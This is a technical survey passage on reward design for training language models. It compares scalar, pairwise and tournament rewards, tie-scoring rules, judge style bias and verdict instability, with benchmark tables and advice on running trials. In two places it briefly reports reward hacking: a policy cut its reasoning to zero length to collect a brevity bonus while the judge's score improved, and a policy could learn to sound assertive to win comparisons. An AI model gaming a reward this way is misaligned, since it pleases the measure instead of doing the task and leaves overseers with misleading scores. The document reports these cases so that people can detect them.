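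The experiments compared RRC with a scalar reward model and with the probability that a pairwise judge prefers an answer to one reference. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, sampled answers in groups of eight. RRC counts each answer's wins against either the rest of its group or eight anchors, which are reference answers from a fixed model. The table shows results with 8-billion-parameter reward models and a policy that reasons before answering.

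| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 55.4 | 38.8 |
| Scalar score | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 42.0 |
| Probability of beating one reference | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 51.4 | 41.2 |
| RRC, wins within the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 46.4 |
| RRC, wins against eight anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 55.4 | 47.8 |

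The first three benchmarks test open-ended chat, and the other two test knowledge and mathematics. RRC beat both other rewards on all five, although on MMLU-Redux it only avoided the drops in score they caused. Taking a majority of eight votes on each anchor comparison raised the AlpacaEval 2 score further, to 41.3.

The comparison with the probability reward is more informative because it compares rewards from the same kind of judge. The scalar model was trained on the same preference labels but not on the annotators' written explanations, so its lower scores may be partly due to less training data.

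RRC also makes more judge calls than the probability reward, so Wang and colleagues gave both the same number of calls, using 3-billion-parameter judges. The probability reward reached 32.8 on AlpacaEval 2 with majority voting and 30.1 with averaged probabilities, while RRC reached 36.4 within the group and 35.8 with anchors. This suggests that comparing an answer with several different opponents is more useful than repeating the comparison with one.

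They present anchors as the version that takes less compute, but anchors reduce the number of comparisons only when there are few of them. Judging eight answers against eight anchors takes 64 comparisons, while judging every pair of answers takes 28. With 16 answers, anchors require fewer comparisons only if there are seven or fewer anchors. Training with anchors was still faster in their setup, taking 10.6 hours instead of 13.2, so the number of comparisons alone doesn't predict running time.

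### Repeated tournaments on research reports

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested single scores, comparisons of all pairs, and tournaments on the same long-form task. A 7-billion-parameter policy searched the web and wrote eight reports per question, which a 72-billion-parameter judge assessed using five to seven criteria written for that question.

In the simplest tournament, a program pairs the reports at random. The judge picks a winner from each pair, and each winner gets a point and advances. The program repeats the tournament M times with new pairings, adds up the points, and rescales them so that the best report in the group gets 1 and the worst gets 0. In another version, the judge picks two winners from each set of four.

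The table gives overall scores on Deep Research Bench after one and two passes through the training data. The last column repeats the first evaluation with a judge that was not used in training.

| Reward | Calls per question | One pass | Two passes | One pass, new judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score per report | 8 | 38.6 | 32.1 | 30.5 |
| A score for each criterion (GDPO) | 40–56 | 40.6 | 50.7 | 33.5 |
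| All pairs | 28 | 46.3 | 50.6 | 35.5 |
| Tournament, M = 1 | 7 | 42.4 | 50.2 | 38.6 |
| Tournament, M = 2 | 14 | 51.0 | 53.0 | 42.0 |
| Tournament, M = 3 | 21 | 52.3 | 47.8 | 38.7 |
| Tournament, M = 4 | 28 | 46.3 | 55.0 | 43.1 |

(GDPO is a variant of GRPO that normalizes each criterion's scores separately.)

Yang and colleagues report a gain of 4.52 points over all pairs for their best tournament, which scored 55.09 after two passes. It beat GDPO by 4.38 points. But they chose that tournament from ten settings, each trained only once. The average of all ten after two passes is 51.8, only about a point above GDPO and all pairs. The results were also unstable, as going from three repeats to four lowered the score by 6 points after one pass and raised it by 7 after two.

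The new judge's scores are stronger evidence, since all four tournaments in the table scored higher than every other method. On HealthBench Professional, a set of medical questions, the same four settings scored 51.1 to 52.5, compared with 51.7 for all pairs and 50.6 for the best single-score method. A tournament is therefore a reasonable substitute for all pairs and probably better than single scores on tasks like these, but a team shouldn't expect a gain of 4 points.

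It is surprising that tournaments could beat comparing all pairs, which reveals at least as much about the ranking. Differences between runs might explain it, or the shape of the reward might, since tournaments concentrate the reward on the best report. With eight reports and a consistent judge, the second-best report gets 0.86 from all pairs but only 0.48 on average from a tournament, because it can never win the final round.

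Running time again isn't proportional to the number of calls. A single tournament took 59.7 hours for the first pass with 7 calls per question, and comparing all pairs took 88.6 hours with 28. The single-score methods averaged 11.5 hours, even though scoring each criterion separately takes more calls than either. The judge has to read at least two long reports for each comparison, and each round of a tournament can't start until the previous one finishes.

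### What a win rate can't express

The average win rate in a group is always 0.5, even when every answer is bad. If four answers all recommend a dangerous dose, the least bad one still gets an advantage of +1.34 and becomes more likely. Training also pushes the policy away from the worst of four excellent answers. Because the average reward stays flat while the policy improves, a team has to track progress with a separate test, as Yang and colleagues did.

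Converting single scores into win rates loses the overall level of the scores, but GRPO discards that level anyway. However, a team with single scores can drop a group in which every answer scores below 4, and it can't identify such groups from win rates alone.

This loss is usually tolerable in chat, creative writing and long reports, because most groups contain acceptable answers and the aim is to write better ones. It matters more when a whole group can fail a fixed standard, as with harmful requests, medical advice, code that has to pass tests, or questions the policy should decline because it doesn't know the answer. RRC's gain on MATH-500 shows that rankings can help even when there is one right answer. However, Wang and colleagues didn't compare RRC with a reward based on checking the answers, which is the obvious choice when a program can check them.

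For these tasks, a team can check each answer against the standard first and compare only the ones that pass. Suppose A and B pass, C and D fail, and A beats B. If each passing answer gets 1 point plus its win rate against the other passing answers, the rewards are 2, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90. B gets a positive advantage although it lost its only comparison. If all four fail, every reward is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group, which is better than learning to imitate the least bad answer. The check can be a program or a single score with a cut-off. Scores learned only from comparisons drift, however, and need calibrating first.

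Comparing each answer with a fixed reference of acceptable quality offers some of the same protection. If the reward is 1 for beating the reference and 0 for losing to it, a group in which every answer loses also produces no update. Using the judge's probability instead of its verdict would remove this protection under GRPO, because small differences between losing answers would again produce updates.

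### Spending a fixed number of calls

Suppose a team can make about 30 judge calls per prompt. It could score 16 answers twice each, compare 16 answers with one reference in both orders, run a seeded bracket of 16 with each pair in random order, or compare all pairs of 8 answers. The ArenaRL results favor using 16 answers over comparing all pairs of 8. Increasing the group from 8 to 16 with a seeded bracket added 9.3 points, while keeping 8 answers and switching from a seeded bracket to all pairs added 0.4. Sixteen answers also cost twice as much to generate as 8, so this advice suits teams whose main expense is the judge.

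A small trial can settle the rest:

1. Sample 16 answers to each of about 50 prompts for every task, and score each answer twice. If the gaps between answers are much larger than the gaps between repeated scores, single scores are probably good enough, and they are the cheapest option.
2. If not, compare all pairs in both orders. This takes 12,000 calls per task, but the team needs to do it only once.
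3. Use the stored verdicts to simulate brackets, pivots and smaller groups without further calls. For each method within the budget, calculate the GRPO advantages and see how closely they match those from all pairs. Check separately how often the method finds the same best answer, because a bracket can do that well while ordering the rest badly.
4. Include some answers with known faults. Agreement with all pairs shows only that a cheap method reproduces the judge's opinion, and the judge may be wrong.

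The trial may show that different methods work best for different tasks. With GRPO, a team can use single scores for code and a tournament bracket for stories in the same training run, because GRPO normalizes rewards within each prompt. With PPO, the team would first have to put the two kinds of reward on a common scale.

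## Testing whether a format helps across different tasks

A team that uses different formats for different tasks has to show that this works better than using one format for all tasks. A higher average score isn't enough, because one format may be better on every task, or the gain may come from better data, a stronger starting model or more judge calls.

### Changing one choice at a time

A clean test changes one of the four choices and keeps the rest of the system the same. Both versions should start from the same language model and use the same prompts and answers.

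| Choice to test | What differs | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Annotators rate answers or compare them | Annotation hours and loss |
| Loss | Training uses single scores or differences | The ratings |
| Judging format | The judge sees one answer or two | Labels, criteria and number of judge calls |
| Reward construction | The reward is a score, a win rate or a bracket position | The judge, the group size and the number of calls |

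Lee and colleagues follow this pattern for the loss when they compare value regression with value difference regression. Testing labels is harder, because keeping the loss the same means converting the ratings into pairs, which discards some of their information. A team can also train each kind of label with the loss that suits it best, but this compares two whole systems, not only the labels.

Comparing a pair of answers in both orders takes two judge calls, the same number as scoring each answer once. But the comparison calls are longer, so a team that pays by the token should give both formats the same total number of tokens, using the extra tokens in the pointwise format to repeat the single-answer scores.

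A limit on output length can also favor one format. When Raj and colleagues capped their judge's output at 4,096 tokens, its JudgeBench score fell from 88.3 to 83.7 because some responses ended before the verdict. A judge that discusses two answers will probably hit the limit more often than one that discusses a single answer, so a comparison of the formats should count missing verdicts separately.

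### Testing whether the tasks really differ

A per-task rule is useful only if the effect of the format changes from task to task. For each task, a team can calculate:

gap = accuracy with comparisons − accuracy with single scores

standard error of the gap = √[(D − gap²)/n]

Here n is the number of test pairs, and D is the share on which exactly one of the two formats is right. With 400 pairs and a D of 20%, the standard error is about 2.2 points.

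Suppose the gaps are +6 points for chat, +5 for code and −1 for safety. To check whether they differ by more than chance, the team subtracts the average gap from each one, divides by the standard error, squares the results and adds them up. The total is about 5.8. With three tasks, chance alone produces a total above 5.99 one time in twenty, so these results narrowly miss the usual standard of evidence for a difference between tasks. They are weak grounds for comparing answers for chat and code but scoring them singly for safety. Detecting a true 5-point difference between two tasks four times out of five would take about 1,250 pairs per task.

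This calculation treats test pairs as independent. If several pairs share a prompt, the team should resample whole prompts to estimate the error. It should also train each version with several random seeds, because the gap can change from one training run to the next.

The team should choose its rule for picking formats on one set of prompts and test it on another. Suppose the two formats are equally accurate on every task, and each measured gap between them has a standard error of 2.2 points. Picking the better-looking format for each task would still appear to beat a format fixed in advance by about 0.9 points on average, but that gain would disappear on new prompts.

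### Measuring at three levels

Accuracy on labeled pairs is the easiest measure to compute. Best-of-N is a stricter test of the judge, because a single overrated answer among the N can lead to a wrong pick. A team should report the best-of-N result next to that of a random pick and, where it can, the best possible pick. If a random pick passes on 60% of prompts, the judge's pick on 70% and the best possible pick on 80%, the judge has achieved half of the possible gain.

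Policy training is the most expensive test, but it can reveal problems that the other two miss. Raj and colleagues' judge did well on RM-Bench, and training a policy against the judge raised scores by 13.2 points on the coding test LiveCodeBench and 8.8 points on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro. But scores for extracting short answers from a text fell by 24 to 38 points. The policy included the right words about as often as before, but put them in a sentence, which the tests penalize. On translation into English, the share of outputs in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%. A team that reported only an average could have missed both problems.

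The judge's own score can't serve as the test. In the same project, a bonus for short reasoning drove the policy's reasoning to zero length while the policy's score from the judge improved.

Using different rewards for different tasks can also change how much each task contributes to training. In Raj and colleagues' training mix, the judge scored 70% of the prompts and a program checked the other 30%. Their training procedure dropped groups in which every answer passed or every answer failed, which removed 35–49% of the program-checked groups and none of the judged ones, so the actual ratio was about 80 to 20. A team comparing two reward designs needs to measure this ratio for both, because a gain on one task may come from extra training on it.

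Tasks that need a cut-off require a separate calibration test, because none of the three measures above detects a shift in all the scores. After setting the cut-off, the team should have people check new answers on both sides of it. If people reject 18 of 120 code answers that the judge passed, the false-pass rate is 15%, and if they reject 6 of 120 passed summaries, it is 5%. The team should also report how many good answers the judge rejected, since a very high cut-off can lower the false-pass rate while rejecting many good answers.

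### PaTaRM on labeled pairs

Jian and colleagues tested PaTaRM at all three levels. For the first level, they trained Bradley-Terry models on the same preference data, starting from the same Qwen3 models. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, medium | RM-Bench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained as a judge | 78.1 | 71.0 | 79.5 | 70.8 | 62.8 |
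| Bradley-Terry, 8B | 86.3 | 70.3 | 84.6 | 70.1 | 56.2 |
| PaTaRM, 8B | 84.3 | 78.7 | 82.8 | 78.7 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained as a judge | 81.9 | 73.2 | 81.0 | 73.8 | 64.9 |
| Bradley-Terry, 14B | 89.9 | 70.9 | 85.8 | 70.7 | 56.2 |
| PaTaRM, 14B | 87.2 | 80.3 | 86.9 | 81.0 | 73.0 |

The Bradley-Terry models did better on RewardBench and much worse on RM-Bench, where both scored below the models they started from. Most of the drop was on the hard pairs, where style is misleading. Both models scored 56.2% on these pairs, not far above chance, so they had probably learned to rely on style.

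The RewardBench category scores suggest choosing the model by task. At 8 billion parameters, the Bradley-Terry model led on ordinary chat (96.4 to 87.7) and hard chat (79.6 to 74.3), the two were almost equal on safety, and PaTaRM led on reasoning (87.8 to 82.0). The larger models showed the same pattern. Using PaTaRM only for reasoning would raise the larger Bradley-Terry model's average from 89.9 to 90.5. But the overall winner is different on RM-Bench, so this rule might not work on other prompts.

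PaTaRM also learned from a larger model's written assessments. These don't seem to explain its lead on RM-Bench, because fine-tuning on them lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score there from 71.0 to 66.4. Reinforcement learning on comparisons then raised it to 78.7.

### Choosing among eight answers

In the Best-of-N test, each reward model chose one of eight answers to each prompt. GPT-4o-mini wrote one set of answers and the smaller Qwen3-4B wrote the other. AlpacaEval gives the win rate against GPT-4.1-nano, MT-Bench gives a score out of 10, and the other two columns measure how well the answers follow instructions.

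| Answers from | How the answer was chosen | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | InfoBench | IFEval, prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | At random | 57.9 | 8.81 | 88.6 | 78.7 |
| | Bradley-Terry, 8B | 59.9 | 9.07 | 89.4 | 80.4 |
| | PaTaRM, 8B | 59.9 | 9.13 | 89.9 | 79.9 |
| | Bradley-Terry, 14B | 60.3 | 9.09 | 89.6 | 80.6 |
| | PaTaRM, 14B | 61.2 | 9.16 | 90.6 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | At random | 14.2 | 7.04 | 84.1 | 66.5 |
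| | Bradley-Terry, 8B | 14.7 | 7.06 | 84.2 | 76.5 |
| | PaTaRM, 8B | 20.0 | 7.58 | 87.1 | 78.6 |
| | Bradley-Terry, 14B | 15.7 | 7.72 | 85.8 | 75.4 |
| | PaTaRM, 14B | 20.3 | 7.59 | 87.8 | 78.6 |

With GPT-4o-mini's answers, Bradley-Terry and PaTaRM are almost equal. On IFEval, which has 541 prompts, the smaller Bradley-Terry model passed 3 more prompts than PaTaRM, and the larger one passed 3 fewer.

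PaTaRM's lead is clearer with Qwen3-4B's answers. Its 8-billion-parameter version's win rate on AlpacaEval was 5.3 points higher, a gap that would be nearly three times its standard error if the two win rates were independent. The one exception is MT-Bench, where the larger Bradley-Terry model scored higher.

Jian and colleagues suggest that PaTaRM is better at finding good answers in a noisy set. Another possibility is that GPT-4o-mini's eight answers were so similar that no reward model could gain much by choosing among them. The results don't include the score from always choosing the best answer, which would help distinguish these explanations. For IFEval, a program can calculate that score exactly by counting the prompts on which at least one of the eight answers passes.

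### Training policies with PaTaRM

For the third test, Jian and colleagues used GRPO to train four policies with the 8-billion-parameter PaTaRM and compared it with Skywork, a scalar reward model. The scores are percentages, and the IFEval score is the average of its four measures.

| Policy | IFEval, start | Skywork | PaTaRM | InfoBench, start | Skywork | PaTaRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 40.1 | 46.7 | 49.2 | 66.7 | 78.7 | 84.3 |
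| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 76.5 | 76.4 | 79.7 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.5 | 87.6 | 89.6 | 85.6 | 85.7 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.0 | 89.8 | 90.9 | 86.7 | 87.8 | 89.2 |

PaTaRM had the highest score in every row. The paper's headline figure is an average relative gain of 13.6%, which combines gains of 22.7% and 26.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a weak model without instruction tuning, with gains of 2.1% and 2.9% for Qwen3-14B. Across all four policies, the average is 8.4%. These figures measure improvement over the untrained policy, and Skywork produced much of the same improvement. On InfoBench, Skywork raised the weak model's score by 12.0 points and PaTaRM raised it by 17.6.

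(One of the Skywork figures must be wrong. Its overall InfoBench score of 78.7 for the weak model is higher than its scores on both the easy part, 77.1, and the hard part, 73.6. If those two are right, PaTaRM's lead is between 7 and 11 points.)

Skywork isn't a matched baseline, because it starts from a Llama model and was trained on different data. PaTaRM also received its fixed criteria for instruction following, which are close to what IFEval and InfoBench measure. A scalar model can't use such criteria. Training the same policies with the matched Bradley-Terry model would have removed the differences in starting model and preference data.

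On mathematics, the comparison includes a reward from a program that checks the answer:

| Reward | Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | Qwen3-0.6B, MATH-500 | Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 90.0 | 89.8 | 72.2 | 77.0 |
| Skywork | 93.6 | 93.7 | 74.2 | 77.3 |
| Answer check | 95.0 | 90.6 | 76.4 | 78.4 |
| PaTaRM | 95.2 | 94.3 | 78.0 | 81.0 |

Surprisingly, the learned judge beat the direct answer check with the larger policy, though by only one problem on MATH-500, compared with 3.7 points on GSM8K. The answer check may have stopped providing enough useful signal. When a policy solves 90% of problems, many groups contain only correct answers, so the check gives GRPO nothing to learn from. A judge that scores the reasoning can still tell those answers apart. Skywork's strong GSM8K result with the larger policy fits this explanation. Jian and colleagues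 stopped training at step 96 to save compute, so the answer check might have caught up later.

### What PaTaRM's tests can't separate

PaTaRM and the Bradley-Terry models match on three of the four choices. Both learn from comparisons, judge one answer at a time, and produce a score that can serve directly as the reward. Their losses differ, and PaTaRM also writes out its reasoning, uses criteria, and learned from a larger model's assessments. Any of these differences could explain its lead on RM-Bench, so the lead isn't evidence for pointwise over pairwise judging.

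Separating the causes would take at least five versions, all trained on the same pairs from the same starting model:

| Version | Answers seen | Written reasoning | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (scalar) | One | No | None |
| B | One | Yes | None |
| C | One | Yes | Written from the prompt |
| D | Two | Yes | None |
| E | Two | Yes | Same as C |

Comparing A with B would show the effect of using a generative judge, and comparing B with C would show the effect of adding criteria. Comparing B with D would show the effect of the judging format without criteria, and comparing C with E would show it with criteria.

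Song and colleagues' matched test of IRPM comes closer to this design because it includes a pairwise generative judge, which did about as well as IRPM overall. In Jian and colleagues' label-noise test, the pairwise judge with clean labels peaked at 87.2% on RewardBench, above both PaTaRM and the Bradley-Terry model. This suggests a possible advantage for comparisons, but the judge's score is from its best checkpoint and PaTaRM's is an average over four runs, so the two aren't directly comparable.

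In a timing test with 8-billion-parameter reward models, a training step also took 25% longer with PaTaRM than with Bradley-Terry (1,230 seconds versus 987).

### When the evaluator shares the training format

The people or models who evaluate the finished system also use a format, and their choice can change which system looks better. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, showed this with models that are now old. They collected ratings from 1 to 7 and direct comparisons of the same answers, then turned the ratings into comparisons. The two formats gave different verdicts on about 60% of pairs, but most of these conflicts involved a tie:

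| Result for each pair | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie in one format, a winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Bansal and colleagues counted a tie against a winner as half agreement when they measured agreement between annotators. By that rule, people's ratings and comparisons agreed 63.1% of the time, about the same as the 62.7% agreement between one person's comparisons and the majority verdict of three others. Changing the format therefore caused roughly as much disagreement as changing the annotator.

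They then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. Each model chose the best of 64 answers to 553 new instructions, and people compared the chosen answers with a reference model's. The table shows each reward model's gain in win rate, in percentage points, over choosing an answer at random.

| Training labels | People compared the answers | People rated the answers |
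|---|---|---|
| Ratings | +5.3 | +5.0 |
| Comparisons | +11.2 | +4.3 |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that each evaluation format favors the model trained in the same format. Their results support this only when people judged the answers by comparing them. When people rated the answers instead, the two models were 0.7 points apart, which is less than the standard error of about 2 points for a win rate on 553 prompts. The budgets also differed, since the comparisons cost $600 to collect and the ratings $150. A team testing a format should therefore judge the final answers by both comparison and rating, and fill in a table like this one for each task.

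### Style and the second answer

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (a different paper from Lee and colleagues' of the same name), tested whether irrelevant changes in style affect one format more than the other. They took pairs of answers from MT-Bench, recorded which one a judge preferred, and had a language model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, but told it not to change the facts. The four open models used as judges switched their preference to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when they compared the two answers, and in about 9% when they scored each answer separately.

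A low switching rate doesn't always mean a judge is good, because a judge that gave every answer a 5 would never switch. The rewriting may also have improved some answers. To address both problems, a second experiment used 400 prompts with three formatting instructions each and a program that checked whether the answers followed them. Making the worse answer sound more assertive sharply reduced pairwise accuracy, especially when that answer broke only one or two instructions. The accuracy of single scores stayed about the same, so on this task the judges weren't just insensitive to differences between answers.

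This seems to conflict with the evidence that comparisons often agree better with human judgments. But seeing a second answer can make every difference easier to notice, including differences that shouldn't count. Whether comparison helps overall may depend on how often the answer with the more appealing style is the worse one.

PaTaRM's scores on RM-Bench offer a partial check of whether style misleads comparisons more than single scores, because the benchmark's hard pairs are built to have misleading style. If it does, switching to comparisons should help least on those pairs. This was true for the 8-billion-parameter model, which gained 3.7 points on easy pairs, 4.8 on medium ones and 0.9 on hard ones. But the 14-billion-parameter model gained least on easy pairs, with gains of 0.3, 3.7 and 3.4. Comparisons didn't lower accuracy on hard pairs in either model, so the weakness isn't universal.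 A team should include pairs with misleading style for each of its own tasks, especially if it plans to train a policy, which could learn to sound assertive to win comparisons.

### Firm verdicts and small score gaps

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much a judge's verdicts change when it repeats the same evaluation. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judged pairs of good answers to 29 tasks. For every task, each judge compared the answers 50 times and scored each answer 50 times on a scale of 1 to 10.

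On average, 13.6% of comparisons went against the judge's most common verdict for the task, but the rate varied widely between tasks. For half of the tasks, it was at most 4% with one judge and 6% with the other, while the worst rate was 56%. The average gap between the two answers' scores was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Yagubyan concludes that forcing a judge to choose can exaggerate very small differences in quality.

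The evidence doesn't show that the small gaps are noise, though they may be on some tasks. A judge can consistently prefer one answer while considering the difference small. The significance test compares the two sets of answers across all 29 tasks, so preferences in opposite directions cancel out. Repeated scores varied by about 0.6 points, which gives the gap between two averages of 50 scores a standard error of about 0.12. A gap of 0.36 on a single task would be three times that. The answers also averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which left little room for a larger gap.

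Per-task rules based on one judge are risky because judges differ in which kinds of task make them unstable. GPT-4o-mini went against its usual verdict in 39% of coding comparisons and 11% of reasoning comparisons, while GPT-4.1-mini did so in 22% of coding comparisons and 32% of reasoning comparisons. Yagubyan estimates that the type of task accounts for about 31% of the variation in instability. But there were only 29 tasks in ten categories, and if each task counts once, sorting them at random into ten groups of the same sizes would account for 32% on average.

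A single comparison matched the majority verdict from 50 repeated trials 86.6% of the time. A majority vote over three comparisons raised this to about 90%, and a vote over eleven raised it to 95%. A team that needs a reliable verdict on a particular pair should therefore repeat the comparison. To estimate a format's average accuracy, it is usually better to use the same number of calls on new prompts, because repeating old ones doesn't reduce the variation between prompts.

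### How the tie rule can decide the result

RewardBench and RM-Bench label one answer in each pair as better, so a judge gets no credit for recognizing that two answers are equally good. Tripathi and colleagues tested whether judges recognize such ties, using pairs in which both answers followed all the formatting instructions. Judges gave both answers the same score on 85–93% of these pairs when scoring them separately, but declared a tie on only 2–7% when comparing them directly, even though they could choose that option.

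Suppose a test set has 80 pairs with a better answer and 20 pairs of equal quality, and two judges give these results:

| | Single scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Right winner (of 80) | 60 | 66 |
| Wrong winner (of 80) | 8 | 14 |
| Tie (of 80) | 12 | 0 |
| Tie on equal pairs (of 20) | 17 | 1 |
| Accuracy on the 80 pairs, ties wrong | 75.0% | 82.5% |
| Accuracy on the 80 pairs, ties half correct | 82.5% | 82.5% |
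| Accuracy on all 100 pairs, ties correct on equal pairs | 77.0% | 67.0% |

The same judgments can make pairwise comparisons look better than, equal to or worse than pointwise scores, depending on the rule for scoring ties. A team should choose the rule before it sees the results and publish the counts so that others can apply a different one. The rule should also suit how the reward model will be used. In best-of-N sampling, for example, a tie between two equally good answers does no harm, because either can be picked at random.

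Forcing a judge to choose between equally good answers can harm policy training. If the judge picks the more assertive of two such answers in a group, GRPO pushes the policy towards assertiveness, whereas a tie would have left the policy unchanged. A team that plans to train on comparisons should therefore test the judge on equally good pairs from every task and check whether its choices depend on length, tone or position.
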